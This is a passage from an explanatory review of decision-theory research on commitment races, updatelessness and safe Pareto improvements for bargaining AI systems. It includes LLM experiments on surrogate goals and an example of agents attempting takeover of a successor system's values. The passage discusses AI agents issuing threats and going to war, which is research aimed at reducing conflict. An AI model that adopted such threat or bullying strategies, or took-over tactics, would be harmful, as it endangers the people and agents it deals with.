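- If only one commits, it takes 60 and the other accepts 40.
- If both commit, neither can back down and both get nothing.

Let q be the probability that the other party has committed. The average payoffs are then:

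- Commit: (1 − q) × 60 + q × 0 = 60 − 60q
- Don't commit: (1 − q) × 50 + q × 40 = 50 − 10q

If the other party commits with probability q, committing yields 10 − 50q more on average than not committing, so committing is better when q is below 20%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each party commits 20% of the time, so they collide in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of their meetings. Each gets 48 on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

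The race gets worse if the committed party demands more:

| Committed party demands | Each commits, at equilibrium | Collisions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% of the time | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Greedier demands make commitments more common, because a party that gives in to a demand for 90 gets only 10 and so has little to lose by risking a collision.

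More destructive collisions have the opposite effect. Suppose the demand is again 60, but each party loses 100 in a collision instead of getting nothing. Committing is then worthwhile only if q is below about 6.7%, and at equilibrium the parties collide about once in 225 meetings. An agent that doesn't much mind conflict is therefore more dangerous to bargain with than one that fears it.

These figures assume that each party judges the other correctly. If both believe that q is 10%, each expects 54 from committing and 49 from not committing, so both commit and get nothing. They can't correct their beliefs in time, because each has deliberately committed before learning anything about the other.

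### When two fair-minded agents clash

Agents can also fight without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and go to war.

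Both solutions are well-known answers to how two parties should divide the gains from a deal. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions often give the same division, but not always.

Suppose A and B can share 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A could use all of it, but B has no use for more than 50.

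- **Nash:** Dividing the pie 50–50 gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500. Any other division gives a lower product, so A gets 50 and B gets 50.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** A could have hoped for 100 and B for 50, so A should get twice as much as B. That gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, two-thirds of what each could have hoped for.

B's limit doesn't change the Nash solution, because it rules out only divisions that nobody would have picked anyway. It does reduce B's fair share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it lowers the most B could have hoped for.

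If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, A demands 66.7 and B demands 50, for a total of 116.7 out of 100. Each thinks the other is asking for 16.7 too much, and each has committed to punishing that. If they had adopted each other's standards, A would have demanded 50 and B 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. Two honest attempts at fairness can therefore end in agreement or conflict, depending on which party holds which standard.

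The agents could instead commit to working out the details when they meet. They would agree on a model of the situation, using everything they had learned by then, and apply some bargaining solution to it. They would then not have to act on poor early information. But they would still have to decide in advance which solutions to accept, and A and B disagree about that.

### Would capable agents race at all?

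Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. For example, a party gains nothing by committing to an unfair demand against a graded refuser, however early it commits. He is also suspicious of any theory on which an agent with less computing power should beat one with more.

Kokotajlo agrees that an agent worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these cases well, but he is less sure that we will build such agents. An agent following CDT, EDT or standard game theory would respond to threats in the way he worries about. These theories work well enough when an agent has no one to bargain with, so a system might start out following one of them. By the time it could adopt a better one, it might already be thinking about what others would commit to.

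But Kokotajlo gives some reasons for optimism. Bullying benefits an agent only if enough of the agents it meets will give in, and otherwise it leads to damaging fights. Agents that learned from humans or evolved among other agents may well have some defences against bullies. An agent that understands commitment races also has a reason to become one that others can't bully. Overall, he expects advanced AI systems to coordinate better than humans do, though he considers the risk high enough to make it one of his main priorities.

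Wei Dai is less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, not deriving one from first principles. So they disagree partly about how much to trust that highly capable agents will find an answer nobody has found yet.

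DiGiovanni thinks success with the prisoner's dilemma encourages too much of this trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and more capable agents should find it easier to cooperate. In Chicken, the players disagree about which good outcome to aim for because each favors a different player, and greater capability doesn't obviously help them choose.

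DiGiovanni also stresses the difference between what is best in advance and what turns out best. Everyone in a war would have been better off with some peaceful settlement, but that doesn't mean either side made a mistake by its own standards when it committed itself. If an agent thought its opponent would very probably back down, the gain may have been worth the risk.

An updateless agent faces the same choice. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. DiGiovanni grants that some kinds of updateless agent could avoid careless commitments, such as one that overlooked a fair solution. But two updateless agents may both refuse to consider each other's demands, because doing so would weaken their bargaining positions. They are then back in a game of Chicken in which neither driver can see the other. Each goes straight if its prior makes it confident enough that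 the other will swerve, and their priors may not match.

Another critic of Yudkowsky's answer points out that opponents can use his method too. An opponent could punish a graded refuser for its standard of fairness, which would give the refuser a reason to change that standard. Yudkowsky says he would refuse every unfair offer from anyone who tried this, so they would gain nothing. The critic answers that the refuser would lose too, and sees no reason to expect most superintelligences to share Yudkowsky's intuition.

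A commenter asked DiGiovanni why we shouldn't leave the problem of commitment races to future AI systems, which should be better at solving it than we are. DiGiovanni would let more capable systems choose the bargaining strategy, but would first put safeguards such as safe Pareto improvements in place. He thinks skill at other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one. People might also build bad commitments into early systems, before any system was capable enough to object. Kokotajlo adds that an AI system could put off thinking about what its adversaries might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain.

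### Taking time but not looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes a related proposal for artificial superintelligence (ASI), arguing that the agents don't have to hurry. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other party and sees what that party has committed to, but it can delay the simulation for as long as it likes. It can therefore think carefully about bargaining in general and choose a reasonable commitment before running the simulation.

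The commitments may still overlap slightly, so the author proposes a rule that limits the damage. Suppose that each side demands 51% of a pie. Each then does two things:

1. It destroys whatever the other side has above 49%.
2. It destroys a further 0.5% of the pie, from the other side's share, for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%.

The second step shrinks both shares a little more each time, until each settles at 47%. The parties lose 6% of the pie but avoid all-out war. Without the second step, a party would lose nothing by making greedy demands. If it demanded 70% from an opponent who wanted 51%, it would still get 49%, the most it could have got by asking for less.

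The rule works much worse for larger overlaps. If both sides demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%, and if both demanded two-thirds or more, nothing would remain. In the clash between the two fairness standards, where A wants 66.7% and B wants 50%, A would keep about 33% and B about 17%. Half of the pie would be lost, though this is still better than war.

On 13 April 2025, the author lowered the solution's estimated chance of working to 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other party accurately enough to come under its influence. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any party that made itself immovable before that party could have known about the exception. The exception seems to have no downside for the agent. It keeps the agent from fighting immovable opponents,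 and it can't have encouraged them to become immovable, because they didn't know about it.

But if agents add such exceptions, an agent still benefits from becoming immovable, as long as it does so without knowing that it will benefit, so the race starts again. The author now claims only that the punishment rule could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter defends refusal much as Samin did in the boulder case, arguing that it can discourage agents from deciding to become immovable. The commenter adds that if many agents tried this, others would come to suspect every immovable object they met. The essay's author thinks this may be right. Even a simple agent might be able to imagine some of the simple reasoning inside a more complex one, and so respond to its policy. This defence relies on acausal dependence between agents that may differ greatly, and it's unclear how strong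 that dependence would be.

### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* describes a way to let both drivers catch their steering wheels. It relies on a shared system for making commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which records when each party publishes a commitment. Three rules then apply:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time after publication.
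2. A party can withdraw its commitment during that time. It submits its final decision in a coded form that nobody can read but everyone can check later, and reveals it once the time is up. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A party can make its decision depend on another party's only if its own commitment becomes final later.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with the payoffs in the table above and a delay of one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game. Bob hasn't noticed, and a second later he also commits to going straight. In ordinary Chicken, they would now be certain to crash. Under the protocol, Bob learns that he was second and submits "If Alice doesn't withdraw, I withdraw." Alice submits "I don't withdraw." When they reveal their decisions, Alice's commitment becomes final and Bob's lapses, so he swerves and loses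 20 points instead of 100.

Bob could still insist on going straight, hoping that Alice will give way. But both of them know who was first, and only Bob can make his decision depend on hers. If everyone expects the second party to give way, that party is likely to be hurt by doing anything else. Without the secrecy in the second rule, Bob could announce early that he would never withdraw, which would start a new race.

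The delay also gives them time to find a better deal. Under a fourth rule, Bob can let Alice make her decision conditional on a later commitment of his, and she can accept or reject this option. Suppose he offers that, if she withdraws, he will stop his car, publicly declare her the braver driver and give her one point. She would get 11 points instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice can then safely withdraw on condition that Bob keeps his side of the deal. But she may reject his first offers to get a better one, and they may run out of time. The protocol might therefore need a deadline for offers, so that both know which offer is the last.

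Getting parties to use the system may be the hardest part. One commenter objected that Alice would prefer a commitment she can't revoke. Another replied that she loses nothing by waiting, since her commitment becomes final before Bob's and he will then want to withdraw. But a party that doubts this could still make a binding commitment outside the system. The other parties could penalise such commitments, though each would rather leave that to someone else. Parties would probably agree to use the system more readily early on, before anyone knew who could commit fastest.

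The protocol's author also identifies some ways around the rules. Bob might refuse to withdraw, even if that caused a crash, to build a reputation for ruthlessness that would help him in later games. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also stop parties from earning a good reputation. Bob could also announce his decision and hire a reliable agent to encode and submit it for him. As long as the agent kept the code secret, nobody could cancel the commitment by proving what the decision was, but everyone would have good reason to believe Bob's announcement.

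The protocol still leaves one race at the start, because the party that publishes first has the advantage even if everyone follows the rules. The protocol also works only for commitments that parties publish in the same system. In Kokotajlo's example, the two warring AI systems changed their own code years before they met, so they had no shared record of who committed first and no period in which either could still withdraw.

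## Fixing a policy for good before learning enough

An agent that becomes updateless fixes all its future choices at once, because its policy assigns an action to every situation it might meet. If it will make just ten yes-or-no observations, its policy has to cover 1,024 possible sequences of answers. The agent compares policies using the beliefs it holds at the start, so a mistake in those beliefs can make any of these actions a bad one. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) worry that the pressure to commit early could lead AI systems to fix a policy before they have thought carefully.

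An updateless agent can still learn. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), Yudkowsky says that such an agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees. But the agent can't later decide that its starting beliefs were unreasonable and judge its plans by better ones.

### A prior that evidence can't correct

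Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World. The lizards like agents that update, and they reward any agent whose policy is to behave like one, even on Earth. Suppose someone on Earth offers the agent Nesov's coin game, in which a policy of paying is worth $4,950. From the starting standpoint, the agent compares:

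- Pay on Earth: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475
- Refuse on Earth and get reward R in Lizard World: 0.5 × R

The agent refuses to pay if the lizards offer more than $4,950. Even if it has lived on Earth for years and is certain that there are no lizards there, it still compares policies using the original 50% probability. It therefore fails to pay in the problem that UDT is supposed to solve.

A lower starting probability helps only if the reward isn't correspondingly larger. At a probability of one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $5 billion. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior, one that gives significant weight to many strange possibilities, to learn which world it lives in. But an updateless agent with a broad prior may keep obeying imaginary lizards forever.

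Wei Dai doubts that this problem is special to UDT. An ordinary updating agent would never eat an apple if it believed that a god who never otherwise intervenes would reward it after death for abstaining. A reasonable prior would presumably make both the god and the lizards very unlikely. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks that updateless agents are much worse off, because an updating agent can at least stop caring about Lizard World once it sees that it lives on Earth.

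### Facts the agent hasn't worked out

An agent can also be ignorant of facts it could discover just by thinking. Suppose Nesov's predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility 50%, so a policy of paying again looks worth $4,950. If the agent then calculates that the digit is odd, it will still pay only if it is updateless about its own calculations as well as its observations, which is called logical updatelessness.

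Logical updatelessness is harder to make sense of than the ordinary kind because an odd digit of pi, unlike the result of a coin flip, could never have been different. So it is unclear what the agent is imagining when it imagines receiving the $10,000. There is also no agreed way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before working them out. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one of its authors concedes this but sees it as a problem for every decision theory that relies on such probabilities.

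Fixing a policy early is dangerous in practice because an agent learns more by thinking than just the digits of pi. It also learns how bargaining goes, what its own plans imply and which of them are foolish. An agent that became fully updateless after three seconds of thought would judge every later plan by what it had understood in those three seconds.

One commenter on Soto's essay proposes an agent that is updateless about what it observes but updates on anything it calculates. This agent would still pay when the predictor tosses a coin, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would do worse in the game with pi, but the commenter accepts this because such games seem rare.

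Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between empirical and logical information. For example, an agent that reads an answer off a calculator has made an observation and also learned a mathematical fact. He grants that this may not matter much in practice. He worries more that other agents won't limit their updatelessness to empirical information, because they may see an advantage in remaining updateless about logic too.

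### Possibilities the agent hasn't thought of

A prior can also leave out a possibility. If an agent is certain that either X or Y is true, it gives zero probability to any third possibility, and ordinary updating can't raise that above zero, whatever the evidence.

DiGiovanni gives an example from bargaining. Alice is worried about conflict with Bob, so she binds herself to accept any offer above 20%. She has never heard of graded refusal, under which she would accept unfair offers just rarely enough to make them unprofitable for Bob. She would have preferred that policy if she had known about it. Because she is already bound, Bob can offer her $2.10 out of $10 and be sure she will take it.

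Macé and colleagues analyze a similar mistake in a game of Chicken. A predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. Alice sees whether it swerved before she moves. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

Two kinds of predictor exist. A normal one does whatever is best for it given Alice's policy, so it swerves if she would go straight regardless. A "crazy" one always goes straight. Alice would go straight if the predictor swerved, so the only question is what she does if it doesn't:

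| Alice's policy if the predictor goes straight | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | It swerves, and she gets 0 | They crash, and she gets −10 |
| Swerve | It goes straight, and she gets −1 | She gets −1 |

If p is the probability that the predictor is crazy, going straight is worth −10p on average and swerving is worth −1. Alice should therefore plan to swerve if p is above 10%.

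Now suppose crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She expects every predictor to swerve for her, so she adopts the policy of always going straight. Then she sees one go straight, which she had thought impossible. If she is closed-mindedly updateless, she sticks to her policy and crashes.

The "crazy" predictor may be rational but have misjudged Alice, or have committed itself to a standard of fairness she has never considered. Alice could guard against such surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which might make her more careful about what she commits to. But she would still need to decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurred to her.

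### How an open-minded agent revises its plan

Open-minded updatelessness is Macé and colleagues' answer. It works as follows:

1. **Trigger:** The agent thinks of a possibility that it had missed. Evidence about possibilities it already had in mind doesn't count.
2. **New prior:** The agent asks what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had known about this possibility. It doesn't adjust them for what it has observed since.
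3. **New plan:** The agent finds the policy that would have been best from that starting point. It can choose only among policies that fit what it has already done.

The agent then follows the new plan until it thinks of something else. The agent keeps a plan if that plan is still the best one under the new prior, or if the agent has already done something that rules out the alternatives. If Alice has thrown out her steering wheel, for example, she can't adopt a policy of swerving.

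The second step is what distinguishes this from ordinary updating. If Alice simply updated on seeing the predictor go straight, she would compare −1 with −10 and always swerve. Normal predictors would foresee this and always go straight. An open-minded Alice asks instead how likely crazy predictors were in the first place. If her answer is 5%, she goes straight, and if it is 50%, she swerves. The average payoffs, if her answer is right, are:

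| Kind of agent | 5% of predictors are crazy | 50% are crazy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and then chooses | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-mindedly updateless | −0.5 | −5 |
| Open-mindedly updateless | −0.5 | −1 |

The open-minded agent never does worse than the others here, but only because it has the right prior. If it estimates that 5% of predictors are crazy when half are, it also averages −5.

Macé and colleagues don't say how to find the right prior. One popular idea is that a new possibility shouldn't change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. If Alice thought A was twice as likely as B, and now gives 40% to a new possibility C, she would give 40% to A and 20% to B. But this can't be a general rule, because discovering C might be a reason to change the relative likelihood of A and B. For instance, learning of a new motive for a crime might make one of the existing suspects look more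 guilty.

### Deferring to a wiser self

Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to revise their plans when they discover a better way of setting probabilities, not just when they discover a new possibility. In 2025, DiGiovanni took up Clifton's more general suggestion that an agent should accept whatever improvements a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse. He calls this "really open-minded updatelessness".

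DiGiovanni imagines an AI system that commits to doing what a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. The difficulty is that the system has to specify what "maximally wise" means. It defines the wise version as one that considers the same possibilities, uses the same principles for setting priors and has the same basic picture of reality as the system does when it acts. This definition seems to leave the system's views plenty of room to improve, since all three can change as it learns.

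But suppose the system later rejects Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities that start from a prior and change with the evidence. It no longer thinks in terms of priors, but its definition of wisdom still requires it to find the best principles for setting one and then act on the result. The system has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism, because its definition allows any prior but assumes that it will use one.

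DiGiovanni doesn't know how to write a definition that avoids such traps, and a system's first attempt may depend on possibilities it hasn't thought of. Competitive pressure might also lead it to commit to some decisions before it has a definition. He therefore asks what an agent would need to specify, at a minimum, before locking anything in. He doubts that we can leave all of this to future AI systems, because the first systems we rely on will shape how their successors approach it.

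### Choosing in advance what to learn from

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid these problems by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to act on. Suppose Bob is playing Chicken and learns that Alice has committed to going straight. If he decides only then whether to take her commitment into account, it has already influenced him, and she can exploit that. If he decided beforehand, he did so without knowing what he would learn. An updateless agent therefore still has to choose which facts to learn from, but it chooses earlier, when it knows less.

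Soto thinks no rule for deciding which facts an action should depend on works well for every agent. Letting an action depend on a fact helps the agent respond to that fact, but may also let others manipulate the agent through it. Which effect matters more depends on the agent's beliefs about whom it will meet. Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way to choose more sensible commitments, but does not think it removes this trade-off.

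Greater intelligence may not help either. Soto compares beating a human at Go with beating a copy of yourself. Only the first gets easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to cheat each other out of a slightly larger share. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

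Demski is more hopeful about finding a compromise. He imagines that Nesov's predictor comes back every week and always refers to the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 each week to an agent that would pay on tails. An updateless agent hands over $100 every week forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish paying by the hundredth week, though Wei Dai sees nothing wrong with it. Demski concedes that the case mainly persuades people who already agree with him.

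He then describes a condition called Eventual Learning:

At time t, follow UDT using the prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit

P_t stands for the agent's beliefs after it has updated on everything observed up to time t, and the agent acts on P_f(t). If f(t) is always t, the agent updates in the ordinary way, and if f(t) is always 0, it never learns. An agent could instead act on the beliefs it held 100 weeks ago. It would then pay the weekly predictor $10,000 in total and stop. On heads it would have received $1 million, so by its initial beliefs this policy is worth $495,000. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because the beliefs it acted on would always predate the latest toss. It would also stop obeying the lizards 100 weeks after finding itself on Earth.

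Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. A critic can object that the agent has a reason to remove the rule and become fully updateless, because at the start it expects to lose if it ever gives up the game. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would choose to keep UDT either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched some basic results about when agents would keep UDT, for several versions of the theory.

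His main argument concerns which prior to use. Suppose we want to build an updateless AI system that reasons from humanity's own prior, but we have only narrowed this prior down to two candidates. The system is clever enough to find out which is right, but if we tell it to stay updateless about this, it will give each candidate 50% forever. It might then carry out a plan worth +30 under one candidate and −20 under the other, because the average is +5. It would do so even after discovering that the second candidate was right and that the plan was a catastrophe by human standards. We would want the system to learn from this discovery.

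Demski thinks we are in the same position with our own beliefs. We don't yet know which prior we would endorse on reflection, so we should update as we find out. A defender of UDT can say the agent obeys the lizards only when its prior gives it a good reason to, but whether the reason is good depends on whether the prior is.

Soto replies that this kind of update isn't guaranteed to be safe, because someone might punish an agent for changing its mind about which prior to use. Demski is willing to assume this won't happen in order to get clean results, provided the theory still behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption fails. He adds that an agent facing many similar offers can accept some and refuse others. Soto agrees, but says the same trade-off remains for each offer. He would rather study which updates are likely to be safe for us, given the priors humans have and the world we live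 in. The human-prior case shows that we shouldn't want an AI system to be updateless about everything, but not which things it should be updateless about.

### More open problems than before

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), now thinks it has shown that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. UDT originally seemed to solve several problems, including Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging. But it also raised new ones, and Dai isn't sure it is even on the right track. Two of his open problems are how to extend updatelessness to logical facts and how to stop commitment races between agents that are still thinking.

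An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) may also have no reason to switch to updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose 99% of a population follows UDT, 1% follows CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.98 points, while the CDT agents defect and average 1.98. One reply is that an agent with any decision theory benefits whenever others wrongly think its choices match theirs. Dai still asks what basis this leaves for calling UDT a clear improvement on CDT.

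UDT also assumes that an agent's values don't depend on which person it is, but many human values do. Someone might care about her own future but not about the future of an exact copy of her, while the copy would care about its own future but not hers. The two would then disagree about what to do, even though they were one person with one set of values before the copying. An agent that became updateless too early might fix one way of handling such values before anyone had worked out a good one.

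One critic of Dai's list replies that work on learning agents has made progress on these problems and supports UDT's basic intuition. Dai remains sceptical because, in his experience, promising approaches in philosophy usually turn out to have further problems.

### Steering what the agent learns

An open-minded agent changes its plans when it thinks of something new, so others may try to control what it thinks of. Suppose Alice would estimate that 50% of predictors are crazy if the possibility occurred to her. A normal predictor that knows this can go straight so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors, revises her plan and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas if she had kept her original policy, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

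Macé and colleagues show that in some problems, no policy is both safe from this kind of exploitation and best by the agent's revised prior. If Alice revises her plans except when doing so would let someone exploit her, she always goes straight. But by her revised prior, going straight is worth −5 on average, compared with −1 for swerving. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit.

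Kokotajlo objects that this brings back the commitment race. If agents give in to threats that make them aware of new possibilities, others will race to make surprising threats. The reply, in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, is that Alice would have planned to swerve anyway if she had thought of crazy predictors from the start. She is therefore no worse off than an agent that had thought of everything, and others can influence her only by telling her things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo answers that someone who gives in to ordinary threats could say much the same. He finds it plausible that an agent's prior is harder to manipulate than its current beliefs, but would like to see how much of the problem this solves.

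The reply is convincing as long as the surprise itself doesn't affect Alice's estimate of how common crazy predictors are. If she thinks it over and arrives at 5%, she goes straight, and a normal predictor gains nothing by trying to frighten her. But an adversary could choose which possibilities to tell her about. It might explain how evolution could produce drivers who enjoy crashing, and leave out the reasons such drivers would be rare. Alice might then settle on 50% even though everything she had heard was true.

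An open-minded agent that foresees such manipulation may decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues list this as a possible reason, since staying open could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Closing its mind could also save computation, or make its policy easier for others to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. But the agent then can't revise its plans to account for anything it has failed to consider.

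## Bargaining methods that make a failed negotiation less costly

Any way of handling threats and incompatible demands will sometimes fail, and the failure may do great harm. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes failure less harmful without changing what anyone demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties, A and B, who would by default go to war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, A would win 60% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. A then averages 30 from the war and B averages 10. If they instead hold a lottery that gives A the territory with 60% probability, A averages 60 and B averages 40, and they don't have to agree on a fair division.

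Informally, an SPI is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, states this more exactly. Let p be the programs the parties would have used, where each program's action can depend on the other programs. An SPI is a transformation f of those programs such that:

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p), for every party i and every p in P

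Here uᵢ is party i's payoff, and P is the range of programs under consideration. Because the condition holds for every p in P, nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go.

### A harmless target for threats

The oldest proposal of this kind is the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal, so that threats target that goal instead of the agent's original ones.

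In the earlier example, Alice can pay $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent decide for him, and it pays such demands 60% of the time. He then makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her destroying his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to burn her $500 instead, and the agent is still 60% likely to pay.

| | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
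|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to press the button | $4,600 | $400 |
| Alice threatens to burn $500 | $600 | $400 |

Bob still loses $1,000 whenever his agent pays, but he now loses nothing when it refuses. Alice does equally well with either threat, so Bob has to give her a small reason to choose the harmless one. His agent could respond to a threat to burn $490 the same way it would respond to the button threat, and Alice would then average $404.

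This requires Bob to know roughly what the button costs Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Tobias Baumann names this kind of private information as a key obstacle. If Bob thinks the button costs $800 and sets the surrogate at that price, Alice will keep threatening to use the button. If he sets it at $100, a threat becomes worthwhile for her when the agent is more than 9% likely to pay, instead of 33%. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) also finds that making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out weakens the target's bargaining position. Under the Nash bargaining solution, if the threat is fully credible, each dollar Alice saves raises the payment by 50 cents.

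Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If she doesn't know about it or doubts that it's real, she'll threaten to press the button, and Bob is no better off.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can give in to threats to burn money as often as they had originally given in to ordinary threats. Each of their 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements, with a threat to burn the same sum.

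Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much less well than two other methods. One was to fine-tune the model, training it to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The other split the task into three separate prompts:

1. Decide whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten scenario.

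The model that responds never sees that the actual threat was harmless, so this knowledge can't make it bolder. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against this.

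The fine-tuning results come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The experiments also had no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so they support the claim that an agent can be made indifferent between the threats, but not the claim that a threatener would notice this and switch.

### A renegotiation program, line by line

A renegotiation program deals with clashing demands as well as threats. DiGiovanni's example has two agents bargaining over which values to give a successor system. A's original program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. Each agent wraps its original program in a new one that works as follows:

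1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the original program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do to each other. Here, B would trigger the device.
3. Compare the outcomes that the two programs propose in place of this one. Both propose that each agent attempt a takeover without any doomsday device.
4. If the proposals match, carry out one's own part of the new outcome.
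5. If they don't match, do what the original program would have done.

A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so neither has gained or lost bargaining power. They still fight, but without the device.

However, the third step requires both parties to make the same proposal. If A proposes a takeover contest and B proposes a lottery that favours B, the device goes off. The parties therefore face a new bargaining problem over which SPI to use, called the SPI selection problem.

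DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. The parties must use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because they can get the same results under any rule by adjusting their sets.

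### The guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to use a program that guarantees everyone at least the following payoff:

Minimum for party i = the lowest uᵢ in any efficient outcome

In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100 and swerving gives −20. The efficient outcomes are the two in which exactly one driver swerves, and lotteries between them. Each driver's worst payoff among these outcomes is −20, so each is guaranteed at least that much. If both insist on going straight, they can fall back on both swerving.

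The guarantee is therefore no better than giving in completely. When two parties divide a pie of 100, giving the whole pie to the other side is efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. That is much better than a clash in which each party would lose 100, but no better than one that would leave both with nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the parties may get no more than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

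The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The parties submit programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code precisely.
- They can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, for instance by using shared lotteries.
- Adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as well as the current choice never leads the selection rule to pick something worse for anyone.
- If two programs serve a party equally well, it prefers the one that is more willing to renegotiate.
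- Each party is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding fallback outcomes that give the other side no more than its minimum, or than it would have got anyway.

Apart from this, the parties' beliefs about each other can be badly wrong, so the result is useful for commitment races, in which agents clash because they misjudge each other. But it doesn't cover an agent that commits early and announces it, because the parties must submit their programs simultaneously. DiGiovanni says that in unpublished work the core argument doesn't seem to need this requirement, though he still wants to check this more carefully.

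### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals both require others to know how an agent makes its decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that need only promises about behaviour. A court or other observers could check afterwards whether the agent kept them.

In their main example, two countries claim a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming everything is always worse for a country than claiming the disputed part by the same means, so neither would normally do it. Yet if both claim everything, one by navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, a higher total than in any outcome they would normally reach.

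The countries can use this to improve every normal outcome. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each pair of choices. For example, if only one writes "navy", that country gets the 8 with probability two-thirds and the −1 with probability one-third, for an average of 5. The other country averages 2.

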